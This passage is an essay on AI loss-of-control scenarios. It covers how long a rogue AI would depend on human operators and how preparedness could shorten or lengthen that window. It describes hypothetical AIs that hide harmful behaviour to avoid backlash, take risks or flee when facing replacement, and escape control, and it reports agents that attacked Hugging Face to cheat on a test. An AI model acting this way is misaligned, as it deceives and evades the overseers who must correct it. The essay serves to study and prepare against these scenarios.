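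Nobody has a good estimate of how long a rogue AI would need human operators. Gruetzemacher describes a short, urgent period in which a capable system has just gained its independence but still relies on computers that people can identify. A public campaign would be far too slow to stop the system in that period. Only staff and officials who already had the authority to act could respond in time. Public opposition would help most if it had secured that authority for them earlier, after a milder incident.

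Preparation can also keep an AI dependent on people for longer. The robot authorisations that Gruetzemacher proposes would do this, as would a rule keeping people in charge of power stations. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend better protection for model weights, which would help keep a system on computers its owner controls.

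### An AI that avoids provoking people

In the example, the 18 months begin when people first see harm. An AI that foresaw a backlash might avoid causing visible harm until it needed people less. Suppose the AI that needs operators for 36 months causes no visible harm for the first 30. Opposition then has only 6 of the 18 months it needs, so it comes a year too late, as it did against the faster system.

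Karnofsky expects something like this. In his scenario, hostile AIs mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow. Scattered incidents occur, but none makes the world give up AI. He compares the AIs to a population that avoids isolated, doomed attacks on its government and waits for a real chance of winning a revolution. Zawahiri gave Zarqawi rather similar advice about popular support.

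Fear of a backlash would still have done some good in such a case. Nobody would have been attacked in those 30 months, which would have given researchers time to discover the problem or replace the system. But people would also have had no attack to warn them. Because a patient rogue AI would look much like a safe one, they might have taken its good behaviour as a reason to give it more access.

This kind of restraint requires an AI to plan far ahead, predict how people will react and keep its copies from acting rashly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed little sign of such restraint. They attacked the company mostly to cheat on a test, and caused an international scandal. More capable systems might be more careful, so fewer incidents wouldn't necessarily mean that AI had become safer.

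Gruetzemacher thinks better preparation could deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because the AI would be less sure of succeeding. For that to work, the threat of a shutdown has to be credible. If leaders were clearly unwilling to cut the power, a capable system might recognize this and not be deterred.

Deterrence may also fail when an AI has little to gain by waiting. Gruetzemacher warns that a system that knows it will soon be replaced may take significant risks. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical AI that decides to flee because it considers designing its own successor too risky. If companies replaced their models often, a hidden rogue AI would have less time to prepare, but it might also act sooner. An earlier attempt could still be better for people, because the AI would probably depend on them more.
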